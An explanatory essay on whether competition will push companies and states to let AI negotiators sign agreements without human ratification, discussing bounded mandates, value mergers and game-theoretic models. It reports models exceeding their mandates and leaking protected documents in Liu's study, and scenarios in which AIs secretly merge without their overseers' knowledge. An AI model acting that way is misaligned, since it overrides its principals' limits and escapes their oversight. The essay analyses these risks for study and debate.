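# Competitive pressure to let AI negotiators conclude agreements without human ratification

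## What it means to let an AI negotiator bind its principal

An AI negotiator is an AI system that makes, answers or accepts offers on behalf of a person, a company or a state, which is its principal. Suppose two rival powers each use one to bargain over how many warships they may keep in a disputed strait. The two systems trade a few thousand proposals and settle on a text within twenty minutes. One has permission to sign immediately, but the other has to send the text home, where a ministry, a cabinet and perhaps a parliament will take a month to consider it. There is no agreement until they finish, and in that month ships can move and a third country may offer the faster power a better deal. The slower power can also accept or drop the offer depending on what happens, and its rival may not want to leave such an offer open.

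People disagree about how much governments and companies lose by waiting that month. If they lose a lot, competition will push them to let their AIs sign without human approval. Otherwise, they can keep a human decision at the end of the process.

### The range of authority

Authority to negotiate is the power to make proposals and work out a text, while authority to conclude is the power to make that text binding. People routinely separate the two. A lawyer can negotiate a settlement for weeks and still need the client's signature, and states give their diplomats a document called full powers, which names the acts the holder may perform. The distinction still applies to AI negotiators, but their speed makes approval a much larger share of the total time. A month for approval is a modest addition to six months of bargaining, but after twenty minutes of bargaining it is over 99.9 per cent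 of the total.

Ratification is the principal's approval of finished terms, without which the agreement does not bind. It is one arrangement among several.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | When the principal decides |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Suggests moves, which a human makes or ignores | At every move |
| Negotiator subject to ratification | Bargains through to finished terms | After the terms are finished; no approval, no agreement |
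| Bounded mandate | Concludes alone within limits such as a price ceiling or a list of permitted terms | Before the bargaining, when setting the limits |
| Veto window | Concludes an agreement that takes effect after a fixed period | During that period, and only to cancel |
| Full authority | Concludes a binding agreement with no later approval | Only when handing over the authority |

Ratification and a veto window can take the same amount of time, but they differ in what happens if the principal does nothing. A government that is too busy to read the text rejects it by default under ratification but accepts it by default under a veto window.

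Keeping a human in charge takes time, even in a game. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared three kinds of AI help for people bargaining over chips: an adviser, a coach that comments on a move the player has drafted, and a delegate that generates the move and carries it out. With the adviser and the coach, latency left players less time to review recommendations and draft offers, while the delegate traded without needing the player to do either.

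Companies that want the speed of AI negotiation without the risk of costly commitments have tended to give the AI a bounded mandate, which limits the terms it can agree to. In 2022 Walmart's international arm began using a chatbot from Pactum to renegotiate 89 of its more than 100,000 supplier contracts, as Eidenmüller recounts in *Game Over* (2024). Walmart fixed the options beforehand, so the chatbot had little room to agree to anything unexpectedly expensive. A supplier could grant an early-payment discount or accept later payment, and in return could get 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart ended the contract. Previously, Walmart could end it at once. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 per cent of the suppliers that took part, and Walmart reported average savings of 1.5 per cent on the spending involved.

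At least one programming tool now also lets the user decide at the beginning. *Trustworthy agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a mode of its coding product, Claude Code, in which the user approves a whole plan before any of it is carried out. The older method asked for approval at each action, and users sometimes stopped paying attention to the requests.

A mandate only helps if the AI stays within it. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested this with limits modelled on the legal duties of a human agent. For each refund, bill or sale, the AI had a threshold at which it could accept alone and a lower floor that it could never go below. It had to ask the principal about any offer in between. If someone selling a bicycle set the two at $150 and $120, for example, the AI would have to ask about an offer of $130. Liu ran 17 openly downloadable language models through 1,435 scenarios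 each. Depending on the model, they accepted an in-between offer without asking, or shared a protected document without consent, in 2 to 23 per cent of episodes. When the principal raised the floor midway, 13 per cent of the agreements that followed satisfied only the old one. A false deadline from the other side did not measurably change how often the models breached their duties.

The best systems would probably do better than these rates suggest, since Liu left out the leading commercial models and ran the others with their step-by-step reasoning off or turned down. The result about enforcement may be more durable. On the single model where Liu tried it, a check written in ordinary code removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements, which makes sense because software can withhold a signature whatever the other side has persuaded the model to accept. The check did not stop leaks, though.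 Models revealed their principal's floor in 2 to 80 per cent of episodes, and against Liu's deliberately ruthless scripted opponent, one sentence revealing the floor wiped out the entire gain of an otherwise careful rule-based negotiator. An AI with a bounded mandate knows its limits and can therefore reveal them. Ratification can avoid this weakness, because an AI that must refer every agreement to its principal need not know the limits.

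Liu's simulated principal also answers immediately, and asking uses one of the ten turns. This is a fair model of texting the owner of a bicycle, but it understates how long it takes to consult a parliament.

AI agents have also been given full authority, at very small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents spent a week buying and selling the belongings of 69 employees, without asking their humans to approve deals or advise them during a bidding war. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Each agent had only $100 to spend, and Anthropic states in a footnote that it does not think agents should work this way in the real world. Its staff add that the law for AI systems that transact on people's behalf does not exist yet. Earlier, in November 2023, software from the British company Luminance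 negotiated a non-disclosure agreement with no human involved, but it acted for both parties and so, as Eidenmüller points out, was in essence negotiating with itself.

### Value mergers

Two negotiators who make a deal over a snowboard or a payment date each keep their own aims. Some writers on advanced AI expect rival AIs to make a stranger kind of agreement, called a value merger or value handshake, in which they adopt one combined objective.

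The standard example comes from Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an openly speculative post published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on April Fools' Day. An AI built by humans to turn the universe into paperclips meets one built by aliens to turn it into thumbtacks. Both calculate that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. But war might destroy the loser entirely, would make both sides spend resources on weapons, and could leave the winner too weak to face a third party. A losing superintelligence might also wreck everything before it was defeated. So both rewrite their own programming into that of an agreed successor, which makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

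Some invented numbers show why both would accept. If war would destroy a fifth of all resources, the paperclip AI can expect 48 per cent of the original total from fighting (0.6 × 0.8) and the thumbtack AI 32 per cent. Merging would give them 60 and 40 per cent. This works only while they agree on the odds of winning. If the thumbtack AI put its own chances above 50 per cent, it would expect more than 40 per cent from war and reject the merger.

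An ordinary peace treaty that gave each side half the universe would also avoid the war. Alexander's post gives two reasons to prefer the merger. First, some resources may suit paperclips and others thumbtacks, and a single successor can put each to its best use without trading. Second, the successor can deal with a third party as a single agent.

The idea is ten years older than the example. On 16 July 2008 the computer engineer Wei Dai posted a short message, *trade or merge?*, to SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology. Dai (2008) compared two ways that companies can cooperate. If they trade, they spend resources on bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but the managers and staff of the merged company keep interests of their own. Dai suggested that AIs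 could avoid this last problem. Two of them could build a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical measures of how good each AI considers each outcome) and hand over all their information and assets to it. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it, and Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If that is right, he wrote, any society of AIs may merge voluntarily until only one is left. In 2019 he turned the idea into an argument about which AI designs can compete.

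Minds that cannot merge could instead agree to modify themselves, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the changes. But Dai also noticed that when only two blocs remain, there is no third party to do this. Two rival powers would be in the same position.

No human approves anything in either account. Once the AIs have principals who might want a say, that say matters more in a merger than in an ordinary deal.

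A deal made by an AI negotiator may be permanent. A bad supply contract expires, or the buyer can break it and pay damages. But after a merger, the AI that represented the principal no longer exists as a separate party, and its assets belong to the successor. The single check that makes merging easy for Dai's AIs is also the principal's only chance to refuse. The merged AIs could include an exit clause, but each side would then have to worry about the other leaving, which merging was largely meant to prevent.

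The terms may also be hard for people to judge, and the 60–40 example already shows how. Suppose that any unit of matter makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack, and that the successor maximises

0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks.

It will make no thumbtacks at all, because every unit is worth 0.6 as a paperclip and only 0.4 as a thumbtack. To get the mix that Alexander describes, the objective needs diminishing returns. For instance,

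0.6 × log(paperclips) + 0.4 × log(thumbtacks)

reaches its maximum when exactly 60 per cent of the matter goes into paperclips. Dai's "weighted average" covers both formulas. A minister reading a one-page summary would see the same two numbers in each, and one of them gives the weaker side nothing.

People can fail to notice much simpler problems than this, such as getting a worse deal because a weaker model negotiated for them. In two of the four parallel markets in *Project Deal*, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either its strongest model at the time or its smallest. The strong model sold the same items for $2.68 more on average and bought them for $2.45 less, where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 for the weak model and 4.05 for the strong one, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. They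 may have looked less closely than a reviewer would, since they were only answering a survey about household goods and couldn't reject any deals. But they knew what their own things were worth to them, and most officials won't know that about a merged utility function.

A principal would also want to know whose values go into the merger. Alexander's AIs combine their own objectives, which may no longer be the ones their principals asked for. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a system named Consensus-1 is a compromise between an American AI and its Chinese counterparts, and the American AI's mission is to make the world safe for an earlier AI whose goals have drifted from its makers' instructions. In another scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a Chinese company's AI combines with a stolen American one in "something akin to a 'corporate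 merger'". The humans in charge of both AIs don't know about the merger, so a ratification requirement would not help them because nobody submits the terms for approval.

These are stories, and the deals in them may never be possible. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds the cooperation in *AI 2027* implausible because the two sides are so unequal and their negotiations would involve so much friction. No AI systems have merged in this sense. Nobody can yet extract a clean objective from a present-day language model, let alone average the objectives of two models. Evidence about AI negotiators comes from deals over refunds, supplier contracts and second-hand snowboards, which is weak evidence about the fate of rival powers.

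### Three views of the delay

On one view, parties that insist on waiting for human approval will lose gains or security to rivals whose AIs can agree at once, because opportunities lapse and partners prefer someone who can commit immediately. Competition would then gradually eliminate human approval even if every principal would rather keep it.

Others think the delay is acceptable. Most agreements worth having will still be available in a month, and a review that stops one disastrous deal can make up for losing many good ones. This argument is stronger for bigger and more permanent deals.

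The parties may also be able to write the delay into the agreement, so that both wait. Each would promise a standstill, meaning it would not change the situation to the other's disadvantage while approval is pending. The faster AI would then have no head start to exploit.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. The case for speed depends on a high lapse risk, the probability that an opportunity disappears while a party waits. It is stronger if a faster rival gains what the slow party loses. The case for waiting depends on a decent catch rate, the share of bad agreements that a human reviewer recognises and rejects, and on bad agreements being common or harmful enough to be worth catching. Each side must be able to verify a standstill over a month in which AIs may get a great deal done. The power that could sign today also needs a reason to accept a standstill, which is harder to find if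 a third power's AI can sign today too.

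## The case that slow approval loses

The idea that competition will squeeze out human approval owes a lot to Wei Dai's work on mergers between AIs. People who design safe AI usually want it to be competitive too, since a safe AI that keeps losing to unsafe ones won't protect anybody for long. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) argued that how well an AI competes probably depends on how well it can coordinate with other AIs. A safety measure that prevents coordination could therefore make an AI lose, however intelligent it is.

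His example was corrigibility, meaning people's ability to shut an AI down or change how it works. Suppose a corrigible AI offers to merge with one that answers to nobody. Giving their successor an off switch would put everything the second AI owns under the control of strangers, while leaving it out would mean that the people behind the first AI lose control of it. Such a merger seemed impossible to Dai, who thought that two AIs whose makers keep different kinds of control would have the same trouble. He was tentative about this, and ended by asking whether readers agreed that AIs would coordinate so easily.

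Dai doesn't discuss how long people take to approve a deal, and ratification is a much milder form of control than an off switch. An off switch would let humans shut down the merged AI at any time, whereas a veto over the merger ends once the principal approves it. A principal that wanted only this veto could still merge with an AI that answers to nobody, though the other AI would have to wait for approval. Dai's argument against permanent human control is therefore strong, but it applies less well to a month's delay.

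Delay still weakens an offer because, until the principal approves it, the AI can only promise terms that somebody may veto. If the terms are worth 100 to the other side, and officials approve four out of five such agreements, the promise is worth 80 today, and less if the other side must keep money or ships in reserve while it waits. An AI with full authority can offer the same terms at their full value. The slower party may therefore have to offer better terms, or lose the deal to someone who can commit immediately.

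Waiting is more dangerous when several powers are choosing partners at once. Suppose there are four equally strong powers. Three have AIs that can agree to a merger tonight, and the fourth needs a month for its parliament to approve one. One of the fast powers wants to join the slow one, which has offered it good terms. But while the parliament deliberates, the other two fast powers merge. The power that waited now faces a bloc twice its size, and its only remaining potential partner may still reject the deal. Accepting worse terms from a fast partner on the first night would have been safer, and the power that waited will probably do that next time. With only two fast powers this danger disappears, because if one waits for the slow power, the other has nobody to merge with in the meantime.

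Being left out of a merger could be worse than losing a deal. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots, as long as the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai's post replied that AIs able to merge would have no reason to keep the peace by law. By the same reasoning, a power that was too slow to join a merger couldn't count on the merged AIs to respect its property.

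### Pressure on companies and governments

Other writers' scenarios start with ordinary business rather than mergers between superintelligent AIs, and also end with people losing control. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in 2021 by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, contains several short stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single company or machine is responsible.

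In the story he calls the production web, companies buy software to advise their managers, and the software soon takes over the managing. Companies that leave these decisions to people fall behind. The most automated companies respond faster, bargain more creatively and have more "deal bandwidth", and they begin to trade mainly with each other. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and governments lose the paper trail. In another version, the banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Eventually the companies' factories use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

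A company that waits for approval could lose a deal because a rival signs first. If a battery maker has one batch to sell and a carmaker's committee needs a month to approve the purchase, any rival that wants the batch that month can take it. If each rival has a one in ten chance of wanting it, the carmaker loses the batch 10 per cent of the time against one rival. With the same one-month delay, it loses the batch 65 per cent of the time against ten rivals acting independently (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

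Delay can also make a deal less valuable when no rival is involved. A contract for extra cooling equipment this summer is worth less if it is signed in August than in June. The company has to weigh that loss against the bad terms its committee would have caught.

The companies in Critch's stories automate nearly everything, from engineering to the chief executive's job, so it's hard to tell how much of their lead comes from signing contracts quickly. Critch doesn't claim that approval alone decides which companies survive, and he never describes a company that automates everything except the final signature on large contracts. Such a company might do almost as well as the fully automated ones.

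Critch also recognizes that speed can be a disadvantage and that human involvement can fail to protect people. In a story called Flash War, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons. In one version, each country's system retaliates automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, people decide whether to retaliate, but they have public instructions to do so and the malfunctioning system misinforms them, so everyone still dies. A minister asked to ratify a deal would be in a similar position if their only information came from the AI that negotiated it. Still, he notes that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace than a fast one.

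In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AIs to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. Companies that keep strict human oversight would then be at a significant disadvantage, and might be unable to compete at all. They expect similar pressure on states. A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation might fall behind one that gives more power to AI, and they list diplomatic strategy among the areas where moving first could bring an advantage.

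But "strict human oversight" covers far more than ratification. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will be cheaper to copy than human expertise is to train, and that it will work without getting tired. A company can have both advantages and still send its ten largest contracts a year to the board. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate what those board meetings would cost. Their argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If progress stopped while AIs still made expensive mistakes in contracts, the careful companies might be the ones that survived.

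The argument about oversight is more convincing when it concerns volume. Kulveit and colleagues think the volume, speed and complexity of AI work may make close supervision ineffective. Suppose a company's AI finishes 1,000 agreements a day and its staff can read 50. After a month, 28,500 agreements are waiting, which is 570 days of reading, and the queue is still growing. The company can't ratify everything just by accepting delays, so it has to limit how many deals its AI makes, let some through unread, or use another AI to read them.

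A bounded mandate relieves much of the pressure from volume, because only unusual or expensive agreements go to a person. That pressure is therefore a good reason to stop reading every contract for paper clips, but not to give an AI full authority over an arms treaty. A bounded mandate can still fail if small agreements add up to something large that nobody has looked at. In Critch's stories, overwhelmed board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

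Ratification might also become a formality. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still make the formal decisions but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A minister could similarly ratify a treaty by asking an AI whether the text is good and signing within the hour. Her country would have no competitive reason to abolish this step, since it would take almost no time. But her review would catch few mistakes if the AI that advised her had the same faults as the one that negotiated.

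### The race to commit

All these deals need at least two signatures, but speed can also help a party that acts alone, for example by making a threat or promising never to back down. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) is about this danger. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose their actions purely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to a credible threat itself unless it cares enough about its reputation.

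The standard example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. So each driver wants to do this first, but if both do it at once, they crash.

AIs could also end up in conflict over something less obvious. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying heavily, but one counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are well-known formulas for dividing things fairly. Suppose the AIs must divide 100 tonnes of fuel, and one of them has no use for more than 50. The Nash formula maximises the product of their gains, so each gets 50 tonnes. The Kalai–Smorodinsky formula gives each the same fraction of the most it could have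 hoped for, so the AI that could use all 100 tonnes gets about 67 and the other gets about 33. A request for 67 tonnes is therefore fair by the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula but bullying by the Nash formula. If both AIs have bound themselves to punish bullies, they go to war, even though an hour of discussion might have settled the disagreement.

A government that needs a month to approve anything doesn't necessarily lose such a race. Kokotajlo warns that "first" in his argument refers to the order in which agents make commitments and learn about each other's, not to clock time. A cabinet that decides today what it will never accept, and says so publicly, has moved ahead of any AI that later reads the announcement and adjusts to it, even if the AI thinks a million times faster. A slow government is at a real disadvantage only when something happens that it didn't foresee, because it can't make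 a new commitment in time.

A fast threat also works poorly against a government that cannot give in before the deadline. If the government's law allows no decision in under a month, a rival gains little by demanding that it withdraw its ships within the hour, since the rival will have to carry out the threat or drop it. The rival would do better to put its own ships in the strait overnight and leave the government to decide whether to fight. Moving that quickly does give the rival an advantage, but it has little to do with the authority to conclude agreements.

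Kokotajlo doesn't discuss human approval, but if anything his post gives a reason for it. He worries that AIs will commit themselves before they have thought enough, and a compulsory month would give them time to think. An AI whose rival had no such month would still have an incentive to skip its own. He described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, though by September 2020 he considered the problem one of the most important to think about. The problem remains unsolved. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, offered a solution, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that the method might stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

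### Why everyone might give up approval

These arguments explain why one party might gain by dropping human approval, but not why all the parties would drop it when they might be better off keeping it. A simple game shows how that could happen.

Two carmakers, A and B, buy batteries from the same suppliers. Each must decide whether its AI can sign contracts at once or has to wait for a purchasing committee's approval, which is slow but stops some bad contracts. The numbers in the table are invented and could be yearly profits in millions. Each cell gives A's profit first, then B's.

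| | B keeps approval | B grants full authority |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 85, 85 | 50, 95 |
| **A grants full authority** | 95, 50 | 75, 75 |

If only one company grants its AI negotiator full authority, it can sign the best suppliers before its rival's committee has met. If both do, neither gets a head start, and each makes 10 less than if both had kept their committees, because bad contracts that the committees would have caught go through.

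A does better with full authority whatever B does. If B keeps approval, A makes 95 with full authority and 85 without it. If B grants full authority, A makes 75 by doing the same and only 50 by waiting. B faces the same choice, so both grant full authority and each makes 75, instead of the 85 each would make if both kept approval. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when both companies are careful and understand their situation, and neither can get back to 85 by restoring its own committee. Critch makes the related point that when a group is walking to a restaurant, keeping one person away can be harder than persuading the whole group to go somewhere else.

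The result changes if a head start is worth less. Suppose a company that grants full authority alone makes 80, because its bad contracts cost more than it gains by being early. Each company now does best by copying the other. If B keeps approval, A makes 85 by keeping it too and 80 by granting full authority. If B grants full authority, A makes 75 by doing the same and 50 by keeping approval. Either arrangement could therefore last indefinitely, with both companies keeping their committees or both going without them.

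Which of these happens depends on how much they trust each other. If A thinks that B will keep approval with probability *p*, then on average A makes

85*p* + 50(1 − *p*) by keeping approval, and 80*p* + 75(1 − *p*) by granting full authority.

Keeping the committee has the higher expected payoff only when *p*, the chance that the rival keeps its own, is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. A company that is 80 per cent sure its rival will do so will still give up its committee. It acts out of fear that the rival will move first, since a head start would earn it less than mutual approval does.

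Now suppose that the slow company also makes 78 instead of 50, perhaps because suppliers hold back some stock for later buyers. A company then makes more by keeping approval whether its rival keeps it (85 against 80) or drops it (78 against 75), so competition no longer gives either company a reason to drop its committee.

In another combination, a company that signs at once while its rival keeps its committee makes 95, and the rival makes 78. Each company then does best by doing the opposite of the other, because the slow one would make only 75 if it also signed at once. Fast and careful companies could therefore exist side by side for a long time, even though the careful ones would be poorer.

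The outcome therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether a company that grants its AI full authority alone does better than it would if both companies waited. The second is whether a company that waits alone does worse than it would if both granted full authority. The case that slow approval loses requires a yes to both, or a yes to the second and some distrust between the companies. Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues, give reasons to expect a yes, and Dai gives one for AIs that can merge, but none of them measures either difference.

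### When there is nobody else to deal with

The carmakers feel this pressure because the suppliers can sell to either of them. The pressure mostly disappears when two parties can only deal with each other. In the disputed strait example, the treaty binds nobody until the slower government finishes its month of review. If the faster power gave its own officials the same month to read the text, the treaty would still take effect on the same day. The faster power gave up its review by granting its AI negotiator full authority, and it saved no time. It may even have weakened its position, if its signature holds it to an offer that the slower power can still reject.

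The five costs of waiting look very different in such a closed bargain.

| Cost of waiting | When others are available | When only two parties can deal |
|---|---|---|
| The prize shrinks | A faster rival may take it while it is still valuable | Both lose, and one side's speed doesn't help |
| A third party signs first | The slow party loses the deal | Cannot happen |
| Rivals form a coalition | The slow party is left outside | Cannot happen |
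| A promise that can be vetoed is worth less | Partners choose someone who can commit | The slow party may have to offer better terms |
| There are too many agreements to read | Rivals conclude more of them | The backlog holds up both sides |

Both powers still have a reason to hurry if the benefits of a treaty shrink with delay, for example because each week without one risks a collision in the strait. But neither can bring the date forward by being the only one to give its AI full authority, so they aren't racing each other. They share an interest in quicker review and can discuss it. A party can still gain from speed by acting alone, through a threat or by moving its ships, but that doesn't depend on whether its AI has the authority to sign treaties.

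Defenders of speed can reply that closed bargains are rare. Companies have other suppliers and customers, and great powers have allies that might change sides. Even if the world ended up with only two blocs, other powers would first have had to join them or lose to them, and those slow to approve agreements might have been left out before the final bargain began. This is a good reply, but it also means that the pressure will vary a lot between negotiations. It will probably be weakest where two powers must settle something that no one else can, such as the number of their own warships.

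They can also reply that principals don't choose afresh for every deal. A company that sets a rule for thousands of contracts will care about small advantages, because these accumulate. If full authority made it grow 2 percentage points faster each month, it would be about twice the size of an equal rival in three years. Many small losses from waiting could therefore leave a company far behind, even if no single lost contract would. But accumulation would equally favour the careful company if bad contracts slowed its rival's growth by the same amount. It therefore makes it more important to know whether the gains from speed exceed the losses from bad contracts, but gives no reason to think that they do.

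The best reply is that some AIs may have no principal to wait for. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may come to effectively own themselves, and the AI in Dai's example already answers to nobody who could switch it off. Two carmakers with committees could each see a reason to agree that both will wait. An AI without a committee would only be delayed by that agreement, and would probably prefer to deal with similar AIs while everyone else was still reviewing terms. The carmakers could then keep their agreement and still fall behind. To protect themselves, they would need a way to keep such AIs from buying batteries, or at least suppliers willing to hold some stock until the committees had met.

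## The case that approval is worth the wait

A company that keeps its purchasing committee will lose some good contracts to faster rivals. Supporters of approval think the bad contracts it would sign without the committee would often cost more, especially when an agreement is large or permanent. Some also think a negotiator who needs somebody else's consent can get better terms.

### Lost deals and bad deals

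Suppose a company's AI negotiator regularly brings back finished contracts. A good contract is worth 100 to the company. One contract in twenty is bad, perhaps because the AI misread a liability clause, and signing it costs 400. The company's reviewers catch 60 per cent of the bad contracts and wrongly reject 2 per cent of the good ones. These numbers are illustrative.

If the AI has full authority, the company signs everything, and the average contract is worth

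0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 75.

If the reviewers have to approve each contract, the company signs 98 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the bad ones. The average is then

0.95 × 0.98 × 100 − 0.05 × 0.4 × 400 = 85.1,

as long as every offer is still open when they finish. The reviewers save the company 12 per contract by stopping bad deals, and cost it 1.9 by rejecting good ones.

Some offers will lapse while awaiting approval. If the lapse risk is *r*, approval is worth 85.1(1 − *r*), which is more than 75 when *r* is below about 12 per cent. Suppose again that each of a carmaker's rivals has a one in ten chance of buying a batch of batteries during the month of review. The carmaker should keep its committee if it has one rival, but with two the lapse risk is 19 per cent and it would do better to let its AI sign.

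In the calculation so far, a company that loses a deal gets nothing. But a rival that gets the batteries might also take the carmaker's customers. If being left out costs the carmaker 100, approval is worth 85.1(1 − *r*) − 100*r*, and the limit falls to about 5.5 per cent, so approval is no longer worth the wait with even one rival.

Each row of this table changes one number in the original example and keeps the rest.

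| Change | Full authority | Approval, if the offer survives | Approval is better if lapse risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 85.1 | below about 12% |
| Being left out costs 100 | 75 | 85.1 | below about 5.5% |
| A bad deal costs 2,000 | −5 | 53.1 | anything at all |
| Reviewers catch 10% of bad deals | 75 | 75.1 | below about 0.1% |

When a bad deal costs 2,000, an AI with full authority loses money on average, even though 19 out of 20 of its contracts are good, and the company would be better off letting every offer lapse.

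But approval is nearly worthless if the reviewers catch only 10 per cent of bad deals. If they catch 9.5 per cent, they do as much harm as good, even if no offer lapses.

### What the calculation leaves out

In the calculation, good and bad offers are equally likely to lapse, although in practice other buyers will probably take the good ones first. This makes little difference here, because even if only good offers lapse, the limit is still about 11 per cent.

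In the calculation, a rejection also ends the negotiation. In practice the company could send its AI back to fix the bad clause and might still get most of the 100, which would make approval more attractive. But if a rejection left the company out, as a lapse does, the limit of 5.5 per cent would fall to about 3 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the share of bad contracts may depend on whether anybody checks them. A supplier who knows that no human will read the contract has more reason to hide something in it. If this doubled the share of bad contracts under full authority, the average contract would be worth 50, and approval would be better unless the risk of an offer lapsing exceeded about 41 per cent. But the company's staff might also test their AI less carefully if they expected the committee to find its mistakes. If that doubled the share of bad contracts under approval, the average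 contract under approval would be worth 72.2, and the company would do better without the committee even if offers never lapsed.

An average is also a poor guide when one AI negotiates every contract. Fifty copies of the same AI may all misread the same clause on the same day, whereas fifty people will make different mistakes. A company that could survive one loss of 400 might not survive fifty at once. The calculation could understate the value of review in this case, because a reviewer who spots the mistake in one contract can have it corrected in the others. But reviewers who miss it once may well miss it every time.

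Finally, the company can choose how long its review takes. If offers disappear at a steady rate and 35 per cent have gone after a month, only about 10 per cent will have gone after a week. In the original example, a month's review is then worse than no review, but a week's review is better than none, provided that people can catch as many mistakes in a week. A company under pressure from faster rivals can therefore try to speed up its committee before it considers abolishing the committee.

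### Agreements that last

A month's delay matters less the longer an agreement lasts. If a treaty would bring the same benefit every month for 50 years, losing the first month reduces the total benefit by 1/600, or about 0.17 per cent. If the alternative is a worthless treaty, a review that raises the chance of a good one by one percentage point gains about six times as much as the delay loses.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an extreme version of this comparison in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper about the speed of technological progress. He began with a reason to hurry. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He gave a much higher figure for simulated people, but thought the exact number didn't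 matter.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, so reducing risk can matter more than speed. He defined existential risk as the risk of a disaster that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it can achieve. Such a long delay can be worthwhile because galaxies last for billions of years, and ten million years is only 1 per cent of one billion.

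A badly designed value merger between the world's most powerful AIs could be a disaster of this kind, because it might be impossible to reverse. By the same arithmetic, a month spent checking the terms would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of disaster by one in ten billion, which even a very poor reviewer might achieve.

The conclusion depends on how much the lives of possible future people matter. Bostrom assumed that their lives would be worth living, that the value of lives adds up, and that lives far in the future should not be heavily discounted. He also considered a view on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view speed matters more, because people alive today could die before the new technology arrives. Even then, a month is only about 0.2 per cent of the remaining life of someone with 40 years left, so a month-long review could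 still be worth having if it prevented a disaster more often than once in 500 cases.

Rivalry is a more serious difficulty. Bostrom compared a future in which humanity settles the stars early with one in which it settles them late, and in both cases the stars are still there. He mentioned only in a footnote that, in larger regions of the universe, another civilisation might arrive first. A government that misses a merger because its parliament was still debating loses more than a month, and may get no share of the future that the merger creates.

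Larger stakes don't raise the limit on the lapse risk at which approval is still better, because they raise the cost of being left out as well as the cost of a bad agreement. Multiplying every value in the company's calculation by a million, including the 100 it loses by being left out, leaves the limit at 5.5 per cent. The limit depends on how these costs compare. If a bad deal costs 2,000 and being left out costs 100, it is about 38 per cent. If a bad deal costs 400 and being left out costs 2,000, it is only about 0.5 per cent. When both cost 2,000, it is about 2.8 per cent.

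Permanence is therefore a good reason to ignore the ordinary costs of delay, such as a month's lost trade, but not the risk that a rival could use that month to shut the slower party out for good. How much that risk matters also depends on who is deciding. Someone who cares equally about everybody may not mind much which country controls the future, as long as people flourish. They would worry more about a bad merger than a missed one, unless they expected the rival to do something terrible. A minister responsible for one country has more reason to fear being left out.

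### How a veto can win better terms

Needing approval can strengthen a negotiator, even though a promise that somebody may veto is worth less to the other side. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956, later included in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain power over an opponent by limiting their own freedom to give way.

His main example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay only $16,000. The buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 from the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. If the seller knows this and prefers $16,000 to no sale, she will accept $16,000.

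An agent can have the same advantage without a bet. Schelling imagined a company buyer whose board had authorised him to pay at most $16,000 and could not meet again for several months. Similarly, if American officials negotiate within limits set by law, and Congress clearly won't return in time to change the law, other countries know that the officials can't concede more. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it at work continually during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

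In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) applied this reasoning to ratification. He pictured each national leader sitting at two tables, one with foreign negotiators and one with the people at home whose support the agreement needs, who might be legislators, generals or trade unions. He called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a win-set. A small win-set can help a negotiator get a bigger share, but it also makes agreement less likely.

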